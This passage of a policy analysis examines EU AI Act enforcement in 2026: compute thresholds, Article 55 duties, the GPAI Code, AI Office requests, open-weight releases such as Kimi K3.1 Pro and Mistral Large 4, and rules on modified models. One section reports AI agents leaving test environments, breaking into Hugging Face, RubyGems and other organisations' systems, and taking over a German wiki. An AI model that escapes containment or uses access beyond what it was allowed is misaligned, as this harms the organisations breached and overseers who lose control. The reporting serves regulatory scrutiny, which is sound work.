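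LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (February 2026) described an internal Commission note that made a review of the compute threshold a priority for the year and gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk. Two months later, Bertuzzi reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one. A higher threshold would benefit companies just above the current one, while a stable threshold makes it easier for all companies to plan training runs that take months.

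In September 2026, after the Omnibus had amended the Act, *Beyond Training* still listed 10^25 FLOP as the threshold in force. There is no confirmed case of the Commission designating a model below the threshold, and the Commission has not confirmed reports that it designated three models in May 2026.

A higher threshold would affect downloadable models first, because they usually trail the best closed ones. At 10^26 FLOP, which China has also proposed as the threshold for its export licences, Llama 3.1 405B would drop out of the top tier. So would every Chinese model released by October 2026, on Epoch AI's estimates, unless the Commission designated it. Their providers would no longer have to assess systemic risks before publishing similar models. Models with a suitable open-source licence would also regain the exemption from technical documentation. The AI Office could spend more time on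 the most advanced closed models, but those are the ones developers can still correct after release.

The Act may allow a way around this problem. Recital 111 states that thresholds could take into account how a provider will place a model on the market. The Commission could therefore raise the threshold for models that stay on the developer's servers and keep it at 10^25 FLOP for models that anyone can download. But that would give developers a reason to keep their models closed. A company could also release a model through an API first and publish the weights later, so the Commission would have to make the lower threshold apply before the weights are published.

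## The Commission's first inquiries into model developers

A developer whose model crosses the 10^25 FLOP threshold has four duties under Article 55 of the AI Act. These duties could do more than most of the Act's rules to limit the spread of a dangerous model, because they may apply while the developer still holds the only copy. The Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal questions three weeks later, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' computers during tests.

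### What Article 55 requires

The provider must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must also assess and reduce the systemic risks that could arise from the model's development, release or use. After a serious incident, it must tell the AI Office without undue delay what happened and how it could fix the problem. It must also adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

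The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists the risks these providers must address, including chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control and threats to fundamental rights.

The cybersecurity duty directly addresses one way models spread, the theft of weights. The duty to reduce risks also affects publication, because a provider that plans to offer its model for download has to consider what people could do with their copies. But Article 55 doesn't forbid publication or set a level of danger above which a developer must keep the weights private.

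### How the GPAI Code spells out the duties

The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the "GPAI Code"), which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. It is voluntary and separate from the later code on marking content. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, and its chapter on safety and security is for providers of systemic-risk models.

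A company that signs this last chapter writes a Safety and Security Framework explaining how it will judge and manage risks across its models. It then writes a Model Report for each model, with the test results and its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. It sends both documents to the AI Office, normally by the time the model reaches the market. The company also commits to having outside experts test the model, with some exceptions, and to monitoring it after release.

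Signatories to the Code promise to go ahead with a model only if they find its risks acceptable. This is the closest EU rules come to controlling whether a developer may publish weights. If a model would be acceptable behind an API but not as a download, a signatory should keep the weights private. However, each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, within the Code's limits, so a developer that wants to publish has considerable room to justify it.

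The Code also suggests ways to release a model gradually. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* gives the example of Mythos, which Anthropic initially offered only to selected partners because of its hacking abilities. The reported intrusion in April 2026 shows that such restrictions depend on good security.

Signatories must protect a model's weights from outsiders and from their own staff until they publish or securely delete them. The Code exempts any model that is less capable than one already available for download. This makes some sense, since a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model. But downloadable models trail the best closed ones by less than a year, so a closed model could lose the Code's protection fairly soon after its release. The legal duty in Article 55 has no such exemption.

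The Code also gives companies five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen days to report an incident that seriously harms people, their rights, property or the environment, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The five-day deadline also applies when a model copies its own weights out of the company's control.

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the Code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which matters most for the spread of models. Meta has not signed, so it must show in some other way that it complies with Article 55. Meta's refusal matters because it has already published a model above the threshold, Llama 3.1 405B, although the duties for that model begin only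 in August 2027.

### What the Commission can do to a developer

The AI Office prefers to begin with informal talks, which the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues". It held them throughout the year before its enforcement powers took effect and intends to continue them. It reserves its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough.

If the AI Office suspects that a company protects its model's weights poorly, it can request the company's security documents and ask further questions. If the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model itself, according to Mondaq. To do so, it can demand access through an API or deeper access, such as to the source code, and it can appoint independent experts. The Commission can then require the company to comply with its duties or reduce a serious risk. As a last resort, it can restrict the model's availability in the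 EU or order the company to withdraw or recall it, although a recall cannot retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

The maximum fine is the same as for the marking rules, 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million. The Commission can fine companies for breaking the substantive rules, ignoring a request, giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model, which discourages them from hiding violations by refusing to cooperate.

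The AI Office has also opened a secure channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build products on someone else's model. The whistleblower channel may be particularly useful for finding poor security, because staff are more likely than customers to know who can copy the weights.

### The first requests

Sources give different dates for the AI Office's first formal requests. Mondaq gives 29 August 2026. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in dealings with the Office, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The earlier date must be closer to the truth, because Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported the requests on 26 August. The later date probably comes from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology,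 which AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) dates to the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

The requests went to two groups. One group, made up of some developers of the most advanced models, received questions about security, independent testing and monitoring after release. According to Mondaq, the security questions covered physical, human and AI-related threats to the models. The Commission has not named these developers. Virkkunen said the Commission didn't write to every developer of the most advanced models because it had already been in close dialogue with some, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

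The other group were companies that had neither published a summary of their training content nor taken part in the informal talks. The Commission asked them for the summaries and details of how they comply with copyright law. Mondaq reports more than 30 companies in this group alone, while AFP and Borak give the same figure for all the requests. The recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia.

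The questions about security matter more for proliferation, because a badly protected model could end up with criminals or a foreign intelligence service, while a missing summary leaves copyright holders and regulators uninformed. A request for information can force a company to describe its protections in a document that the Commission may later check, but it can't make the model safer by itself.

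Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for evaluating models has 36 staff, about one for each company that received a letter. A Commission official gave Soares slightly different figures, counting 145 people in the whole AI Office, including 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in the team for regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the 2027 EU budget.

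Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Office can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. Even a few dozen staff could probably examine the handful of companies with the most capable models. Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI told Soares that the Office should concentrate on those companies.

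### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had left an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that there were more than 700 agents, running on two models. The same month, Anthropic announced that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot have had similar incidents.

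Earlier cases have since come to light. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* reports that OpenAI's agents had entered RubyGems, a platform for sharing software, in May. RubyGems stopped accepting new users for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files. OpenAI said the agents were only trying to get internet access for harmless tasks. Other OpenAI agents took over an abandoned German wiki and exchanged about 18,000 posts there over two months.

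These reports describe agents breaking into other people's systems, not a model's weights leaking. A company whose model still runs on its own computers can shut it down. The incidents are still relevant to weight theft, because an agent that can break into one company's servers might also be able to copy a model from another's. Security designed to stop human intruders may not be enough if the developer's own agents are already inside its network.

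The incidents also tested the duty to report. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes a Commission official saying that both companies had informed the Commission before they disclosed the incidents publicly in July. In September, however, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on RubyGems. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the Act doesn't make entirely clear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

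OpenAI did file a report on the German wiki, but the Commission would not say when. TNW points out that the agents stole nothing and caused no measurable harm, so it is unclear which deadline applied, if any. The summary of *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) makes a similar distinction between the Hugging Face break-in, which was reportable, and future incidents, which may not be. This uncertainty is a weakness in the rules, since an escape that does no damage can reveal the same fault as one that does.

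A company also cannot report an incident it hasn't noticed. Outside researchers, not OpenAI or the AI Office, discovered the agents on the wiki. Virkkunen told ECO that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, and that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press.

### Do the duties apply before release?

An "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in, according to OpenAI's technical report, as cited in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026). If the duties in Article 55 begin only when a model reaches the market, they may never have applied to this one.

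The case for that reading is that the Act is product legislation, as the legal scholar Gianmarco Gori told Soares (2026) in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*. Most of the Act's duties depend on placing a product on the market or putting it into service. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model's release. Lawmakers had good reason for this exclusion, because a laboratory has to build and study a model before it can know whether the model is safe to sell.

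But other parts of the Act imply that the Commission will supervise models earlier. For example, developers can be required to give notice before training begins that a model will cross the compute threshold. Article 55 itself mentions risks that arise from development. The Commission told Soares that the duties to assess and mitigate risks apply from the start of the main training run until the model is retired.

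A company can also use a model extensively without releasing it. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) calls this internal deployment, where only the company that developed the model can use it. Apollo is especially concerned about models that carry out AI research on their own. Pistillo's longer memorandum, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025), finds four possible ways to bring such models under the Act, but treats the research exception as a complicated obstacle.

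One of the Act's recitals excludes a provider's own model if the provider uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes much of the code for a commercial chatbot might not qualify for this exclusion, but it is harder to bring a model under the Act if the company only tests it.

According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model got out of the test environment and affected the EU market. The official gave the Hugging Face break-in as an example.

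This would let the Commission act after an accident, but it is difficult to reconcile with a duty to prevent accidents or with the Commission's statement that the duties apply from the start of training. A company can hardly assess a risk in advance if its duty to do so begins only after the harm has occurred. The Commission may mean that the duties cover the whole life of any model that eventually reaches the market, but that would still leave out a research model that never does.

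The gap is particularly serious for theft. A developer's newest unreleased model may be its most capable, and therefore the one thieves most want. The GPAI Code asks signatories to protect unreleased weights. But if the legal duty begins only at release, a developer that hasn't signed could leave its unreleased weights poorly protected without breaking Article 55.

The Commission may be able to avoid the question in OpenAI's case. Stan reports that one of the two models in the Hugging Face break-in was OpenAI's flagship, Sol. If Sol was already on the EU market, the Commission could examine how OpenAI had assessed and controlled it. OpenAI could still contest penalties, because its duties had applied since August 2025 but the Commission's power to fine took effect only after the break-in.

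### The November questions and the dispute over enforcement

On 6 November 2026, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. Virkkunen told ECO that both companies had reported incidents, but that their reports did not give an overall picture. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved and which incidents were in Europe. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

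News outlets described the Commission's inquiries as an investigation in October, but the Commission had formally only asked for information. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Its unnamed sources said that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, despite the Act's exemptions for research. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. If it opens proceedings, the companies will have a strong incentive to challenge its view of unreleased models in court.

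Virkkunen said that the EU has sufficient tools to deal with AI systems that get out of control and that its rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to the Arabic-language news site Arab48. A Commission spokesperson said in September that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, agrees that the legal powers exist, but told Soares that the AI Office needs more money, expertise and political backing to use them.

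Civil-society groups mostly want the Commission to use the powers it has. In an open letter that Uuk describes, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain urged EU leaders to follow the requests for information with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also objected that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own reports. They want the EU to be able to check those reports independently, including training compute figures and safety test results.

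The incidents support them on this point. If companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing, even an honest report may be incomplete. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider could also say it had fixed a problem or replaced the model. Pandit suggested that regulators clarify which safeguards they could require, such as cutting a model off from the internet until the provider fixes a safety problem.

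The Commission also has political reasons for caution. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies, and Bloomberg expects that formal proceedings would increase tensions. But if a company expects the Commission never to do more than ask questions, it has less reason to spend heavily on security.

Some duties would be easier to check independently than others. The AI Office can test a model's ability to hack or give dangerous advice if it has access to the model, but such a test can't show whether an employee could copy the weights onto a hard drive. To find that out, somebody would have to examine the company's computers and procedures. Mondaq describes a power to inspect premises and interview people, but only for the AI systems that the Office supervises. For models, it mentions evaluations and requests for information, so the Office may have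 to rely largely on documents and outside audits to judge how well a developer protects its weights.

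## Downloadable models from outside the EU

Protecting a model's weights from theft matters much less once the developer publishes them. On 4 November 2026, Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, its most capable downloadable model so far. People in the EU with enough hardware can now run the model without dealing with Moonshot. The AI Act still applies to the release, but most of the duties fall on a company in China.

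### Which tier Kimi K3.1 Pro belongs to

Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October through its website, apps and API, and put the weights on Hugging Face twelve days later. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the model has about 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them at a time. news.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* describes it as a further-trained version of Kimi K3. Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*.

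Outsiders can only estimate K3's training compute. Wallstreetcn's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练* notes that Moonshot disclosed neither the number of training tokens nor the chips it used. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) reported 15.5 trillion tokens for the previous generation. The same number would put K3 at about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 3% below the threshold for systemic risk. With 36 trillion tokens, which some other developers have used, the total would be about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

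The lower estimate covers only the main training run. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a provider's later work on a model counts as part of the same model, so Moonshot must add the compute used for further training of both K3 and K3.1 Pro. The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro* cites a company statement that this further training took significantly more compute for K3.1 Pro than for K3. An extra 3% would cross the threshold, so K3.1 Pro is probably a systemic-risk model, although only Moonshot has the figures to check. A provider whose model starts just below the threshold must track its total compute and notify the Commission if an update will take it over.

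If K3.1 Pro did fall just short, the Commission would have a good case for designating it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* puts the new design's overall efficiency at about 2.5 times that of K2. At that ratio, 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP spent on K3 would achieve as much as 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP spent on K2.

Moonshot would also struggle to argue that the model is too weak for the top tier. In the company's own tests, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which measures how well a model works on a computer's command line, compared with 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, K3.1 Pro scored 70% with tools and Opus 5.5 scored 67.7%. K3.1 Pro did a little worse than both American models in computer-aided design. A company can choose tests that suit its model, but Moonshot would find it hard to advertise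 K3.1 Pro as a match for the leading models and then tell the Commission the opposite.

Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, written when K3 came out in July, estimated that the lead of closed models over open ones, or of American models over Chinese ones, had shrunk from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5 months. That would leave regulators less time to prepare.

### When an upload counts as placing on the market

Most duties for models begin when the provider first makes the model available in the EU. The guidelines' examples include offering it through an API or a phone app, supplying a physical copy, and uploading it to a public repository for direct download. A free download counts if the provider supplies the model "in the course of a commercial activity". Moonshot sells access to K3.1 Pro, so the free version very likely meets that condition. It is less clear whether a volunteer with no business would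 meet it, and the guidelines leave such questions to case-by-case assessment.

The provider is the company that developed and uploaded the model, and Hugging Face does not become the provider by hosting the file. K3.1 Pro reached the EU market on 23 October if customers in the EU could use the API that day, or in July if it is legally the same model as K3. The upload therefore probably did not determine when the model reached the market.

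Moonshot published K3's weights six days before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine model providers and order models withdrawn. The providers' duties had already applied to new models for almost a year, and K3 was too new to qualify for the longer transition period given to models already on the market in August 2025. But the Commission could not enforce those duties while Moonshot still held the only copy of K3.

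A developer can use its licence to try to stay out of the EU market. Tencent, another Chinese company, published its Hunyuan-Large model in 2024 under a licence that does not apply in the EU. Under the guidelines, the original developer can be free of a provider's duties if it clearly and unequivocally excludes distribution and use in the EU, including use in products that other companies build for the EU market.

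If a company ignores such a licence and uses the model in a product it sells in the EU, the Commission considers that company the provider of the model. A software firm in Lyon that built a customer-service assistant on the model, for example, would have to publish a summary of training data it had never seen. The developer could also sue the firm for breaking the licence, so a careful firm would choose another model.

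Without an exclusion, the original developer remains responsible for its model even if it has never dealt with Europe. For example, if a company in Singapore downloaded Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, built a recruitment tool on it and sold the tool in Germany, the company would be responsible for the tool and Moonshot for the model.

These rules ensure that someone is responsible for any model on sale in the EU, but they do not keep the model itself out. The guidelines discuss a developer excluding the EU when it supplies a customer elsewhere. It is less clear that a sentence in a licence is enough to exclude the EU when anyone there can download the model. A private person who downloads it breaks the licence at most, and only the developer could take action over that.

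### Who answers for a foreign provider

A provider based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing a general-purpose model on the market. Under Article 54, the representative checks that the provider has written the technical documentation and met its other duties, keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years, and answers the AI Office's questions. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office why.

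The EU representative of a company like Moonshot is useful to the AI Office because it provides an address in the EU, documents within the Office's reach and possibly an early warning. However, the representative does not control the weights and has no say in when the provider publishes them. Fines for breaching the duties for models fall on the provider, so the Commission could not collect them from the representative's EU assets.

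### The open-source exemption

Providers of free and open-source models do not have to appoint a representative, write technical documentation for the authorities, or write documentation for companies that build on the model, unless the model poses systemic risk. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that open-source models support research and innovation, and that their openness already makes them transparent. If anyone can inspect the weights and read how the model works, a separate file for the authorities adds less. The two remaining duties cover what the weights do not show: which books or websites the developer used for training, and whether it respected copyright.

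The licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model. The developer can ask for credit and can require people who pass on altered versions to use the same terms. It can also forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restrictions are proportionate and do not unfairly single out particular groups. It can check users' identities for security reasons, as long as it does not unfairly turn people away because of their country of origin. The licence does not qualify if it bans commercial use or requires companies above a certain size to buy a separate licence.

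A provider loses the exemption if it makes money from access to the model. The Commission interprets this broadly, so a provider also loses the exemption if it offers the model only on its own website and shows visitors paid advertisements there, or if it collects personal data in exchange for access, unless the data is only for security. It can still sell optional support or a premium version with extra features.

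The developer must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, including its abilities and limitations. It does not have to publish the training data or the training code, so "open-source" has a looser meaning here than many programmers would accept.

K3.1 Pro probably fails these conditions. Metro Libre reports that a company must sign an agreement with Moonshot if it offers the model to others as a service and has revenue of more than $20 million a year. This requirement is very close to the separate commercial licences that the Commission gives as an example of what disqualifies a provider. Products with over 100 million monthly users, or over $20 million in monthly revenue, must also display the model's name, which might be acceptable because it resembles a request for credit.

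Few companies will reach $20 million from hosting Kimi, so for nearly everybody the licence works much like an open-source one, but the guidelines have no exception for such a licence. A court could be more lenient, since the guidelines are not binding. On the Commission's reading, Moonshot needs a representative and full documentation even if K3.1 Pro is not above the compute threshold.

Oddly, a laboratory that asks its largest customers for a share of their revenue therefore has more duties than one that gives everything away. DeepSeek published R1 under the standard MIT licence, which has almost no conditions. A Chinese laboratory that releases a new model under the same licence, trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, needs no representative in the EU and no documentation for the authorities. The AI Office will therefore have the least information about some of the models that spread most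 freely, although the exemption seems a fair reward for openness.

Providers of open-source models are exempt from documentation duties and from appointing a representative. They lose this exemption if the model poses systemic risk, because openness does not make a model safe. The exemption never covered the duties to test a systemic-risk model and reduce its risks.

### Mistral's Large 4

The French company Mistral made a similar release a few days before Moonshot. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports that Mistral first offered Large 4 through its API on 6 October and published the weights on 29 October. The model has 128 experts and uses four of them at a time, plus one that is always active.

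| | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mistral Large 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's base | Beijing | Paris |
| Time between API launch and publication of weights | 12 days | 23 days |
| Total parameters | 2.8 trillion | About 1 trillion |
| Active parameters | 104 billion | 52 billion |
| Training tokens needed to reach 10^25 FLOP | About 16 trillion | About 32 trillion |
| Who needs a separate agreement to offer the model as a service | Companies with over $20 million in annual revenue | Every company |
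| Authorised representative | Required on the Commission's reading | Not required |

Mistral's documents do not state which tier Large 4 is in. The model would need twice as many training tokens as K3 to reach the threshold, so the European model may well have lighter duties than the Chinese one. Mistral's licence is stricter than Moonshot's because anyone offering Large 4 as a service needs a commercial licence. Mistral therefore probably cannot use the open-source exemption either, but as an EU company it does not need a representative in any case.

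Mistral has also signed the GPAI Code, so the Commission will mainly check whether it keeps to the Code and can take this into account when setting a fine. Moonshot appears not to have signed. A provider that hasn't signed has to explain how its own measures satisfy the law, for example by comparing them with the Code, and can expect more requests for information and for access to its models. Signing makes less difference to Large 4 if the model is below the threshold, because Mistral can then choose whether to apply the Code's safety chapter to it.

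The two companies chose different protections against hacking. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data. Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious requests about cyberattacks, but acknowledges that the model could make real attacks easier. Since fine-tuning can undo refusals, that rate mainly applies to the unmodified model.

Downloaded copies of Mistral's Large 4 are as hard for the Commission to retrieve as copies of K3.1 Pro. But the Commission has more influence over Mistral's next model, because Mistral has its headquarters in the EU and raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of more than €21 billion. With so much to lose in Europe, Mistral is likely to listen if the AI Office asks it to delay a release or run more tests first.

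### Who can run a model this large

K3.1 Pro is free to download but not to run. According to Wallstreetcn, K3's weights alone are about 5.56 terabytes in a common 16-bit format. That would fill the memory of roughly 70 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Storing each weight in 4 bits would cut this to about 1.4 terabytes, or 18 chips, probably with some loss of quality. Mistral's examples for Large 4 all use eight chips.

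People therefore cannot run K3.1 Pro on a gaming computer at home, as they can with image generators. Most users will reach it through Moonshot or a cloud company that hosts a copy, and authorities can find cloud companies. This gives regulators more influence over very large models than over small ones, at least for now. It helps little against states or well-funded criminal groups, because they can rent or buy the chips to run the model themselves. Others can also distil a published model into smaller ones that need much less hardware.

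European companies have good reasons to use such models. A bank that runs K3.1 Pro on its own servers does not have to send customers' data to Beijing or California. Companies that don't want to run it themselves can use Moonshot's API for $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a third less than it charged for K3.

European companies' use of downloadable models is hard to measure. A company can run a copy without opening an account with the developer or notifying the AI Office. Download counts are a poor measure of use, since one download can serve ten thousand employees or never be used.

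The EU can at least test these models without asking permission. Mistral says that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is testing open and closed models to understand what they can do in cyberattacks and defence. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building its own secure test environments so that it does not have to rely on companies' statements. To test K3.1 Pro, evaluators need only the weights and enough chips. If they find a dangerous ability, they can warn hospitals or power companies, and the Commission can use the results to designate a model.

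### The AI Office's requests to Chinese companies

In an interview that Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October, Henna Virkkunen said that several Chinese companies were among those that had received binding requests for information from the AI Office. The report does not name the companies or mention any replies. Virkkunen also warned that highly capable models could in future help people develop biological weapons or fall into the hands of terrorists.

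Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of each request, set a deadline and warn of fines for false or incomplete answers. The Commission must keep business secrets in the replies confidential, so the lack of public answers is not evidence that the Chinese companies refused to cooperate.

An earlier dispute with DeepSeek is not encouraging, though. In May 2025, Meike Kamp, Berlin's data protection commissioner, asked the company to meet EU rules on sending personal data abroad or withdraw its app voluntarily. DeepSeek did neither, according to Mediafax's *O aplicație de inteligență artificială riscă să fie eliminată din magazinele Apple*. A month later, Kamp asked Apple and Google to remove the app from their German stores. Italy had blocked the app in its stores earlier that year.

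The request to Apple and Google was a sensible response to the privacy problem, because DeepSeek stored users' questions and uploaded files on computers in China. The complaint did not apply to people who ran DeepSeek's published weights on their own computers, because they sent the company no data.

### What the Commission can do after publication

Suppose the AI Office finds in December 2026 that Moonshot never properly assessed the risks of K3.1 Pro, and that the model gives real help with a dangerous kind of attack. The Commission could fine Moonshot, but it might have trouble collecting the money. Google, which the Commission fined €890 million under another digital law in July 2026, has an enormous business in Europe. Chinese courts are unlikely to enforce an EU fine, so the strength of the threat depends on how much Moonshot wants to sell to European customers. A fine might still persuade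 the company to test its next model more carefully.

The Commission could also order Moonshot to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These terms come from product law, under which a manufacturer can stop delivering a faulty toaster and ask customers to return theirs. The Act defines the recall of an AI system as getting it returned to the provider, taken out of service or disabled. Moonshot could switch off its API for European customers and delete the files from its Hugging Face page. But a customer who returns a file can keep a copy, and Moonshot cannot disable a model running on somebody else's computer.

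If Moonshot ignored the order, the Commission could turn to Hugging Face. The AI Act's duties for models do not apply to a website that only hosts them. Under the Digital Services Act, however, a hosting company that learns of illegal content must act quickly or risk liability for it. The definition of illegal content is broad and might include a model whose provider has broken the AI Act, but this is untested. Hugging Face might well cooperate without a court ruling, as it reportedly did after the Australian regulator's warning about models used to make sexual images of children.

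Removal from Hugging Face would matter more for K3.1 Pro than for a small model, because it is inconvenient to find another source for several terabytes of data, and most of those able to run the model are organisations that prefer to get it from an official page. Other copies would still circulate, and most people sharing them would not be breaking Moonshot's licence, which allows redistribution.

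The Commission's order would bind Moonshot as the provider, not a company in the EU that had downloaded the model in November. If that company uses the model in a product, the authorities can act against the product under the rules for AI systems. If it uses the model only to summarise its own meetings, the company has few duties under the Act and could keep using the model. The order also would not stop a criminal group from using a copy it already had.

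The best time to act would have been between 23 October and 4 November, when customers could use K3.1 Pro but only Moonshot had the weights. Twelve days is too short for the AI Office to request documents, test the model and hear the company's side. For a systemic-risk model, the provider's notice to the Commission should give much earlier warning, if the provider sends it. The Act sets no minimum time between offering a model through an API and publishing its weights. A gap of several months for the most capable models would give outside testers time to find problems while the developer could still fix them, and would burden the developer less than a ban on publication.

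Even a successful intervention in those twelve days would have left K3 in circulation, because its weights had been public since July. Moonshot took only about three months to produce a better version. A company that wants the best model will soon replace K3.1 Pro with something newer, so the Commission may gain more from influencing the next release than from pursuing the last one. However, someone who has found that K3.1 Pro can help with an attack has no reason to upgrade.

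## Modified copies and the one-third rule

Anyone who has downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro can retrain it and publish the result under a new name. The new version may behave quite differently from the model that Moonshot tested, and Moonshot may never hear of it. The AI Act doesn't settle who is responsible for the altered model, according to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission based the answer mainly on how much compute the modification uses. Under this test, almost no one who alters a model takes on a provider's duties.

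### When a modifier becomes a provider

Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Because that is hard to judge, the European Commission uses compute as an indicator. A modification normally counts as significant if it takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

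*General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, treats a significant change to the model as the real test and the one-third figure as a rule of thumb. In its answers to common questions, however, the European Commission writes that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances" and mentions no test except the one-third figure. Someone who made a model far more dangerous with a small change could therefore count as a provider under the guidelines but not under the answers. Only the EU's Court of Justice could settle which reading is right.

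The limit is a fraction because training a large model on a given amount of new data takes more compute than training a small one on the same data. A limit set at a fixed number of operations might cover a light adaptation of K3.1 Pro but miss a complete overhaul of a model that runs on a phone.

If a modifier can neither find out nor estimate how much compute the original took to train, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) for any other general-purpose model. A modifier could misjudge the tier of a model like K3.1 Pro, which is probably above the systemic-risk threshold but whose developer hasn't published the compute figures. The limit they use would then be wrong by a factor of 100.

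A modifier that exceeds the one-third threshold has to document only the modification, and its copyright policy and public summary need to cover only the new training data. The duties are much heavier if the original is a systemic-risk model. The Commission presumes that the new version is also a systemic-risk model, so the modifier must notify the Commission and take on all the duties in Article 55. The Commission reasons that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large change will affect the risks.

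This implies that the original provider should foresee what smaller changes can do, which seems a sensible way to divide the work. But only providers of systemic-risk models have a duty to assess such risks. If somebody makes a small but dangerous change to a less capable model, perhaps nobody had to consider that possibility.

The one-third figure appears not to have changed in 2026. The Commission has been preparing further guidelines on modifications, but these concern high-risk systems such as recruitment software, which have a separate rule, as CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains.

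Under the 2025 consultation draft, a modifier would also have become a provider if the original training and the modification together took a model over 10^25 FLOP for the first time. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, welcomed this because it would stop companies from avoiding the top tier by dividing the training among several firms. The final guidelines do not include this test for modifiers. If one firm trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^24, the result is over the threshold, but the one-third test does not make the second firm a provider because it added compute equal to only 22% of the original.

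### From a small fine-tune to Cursor's coding model

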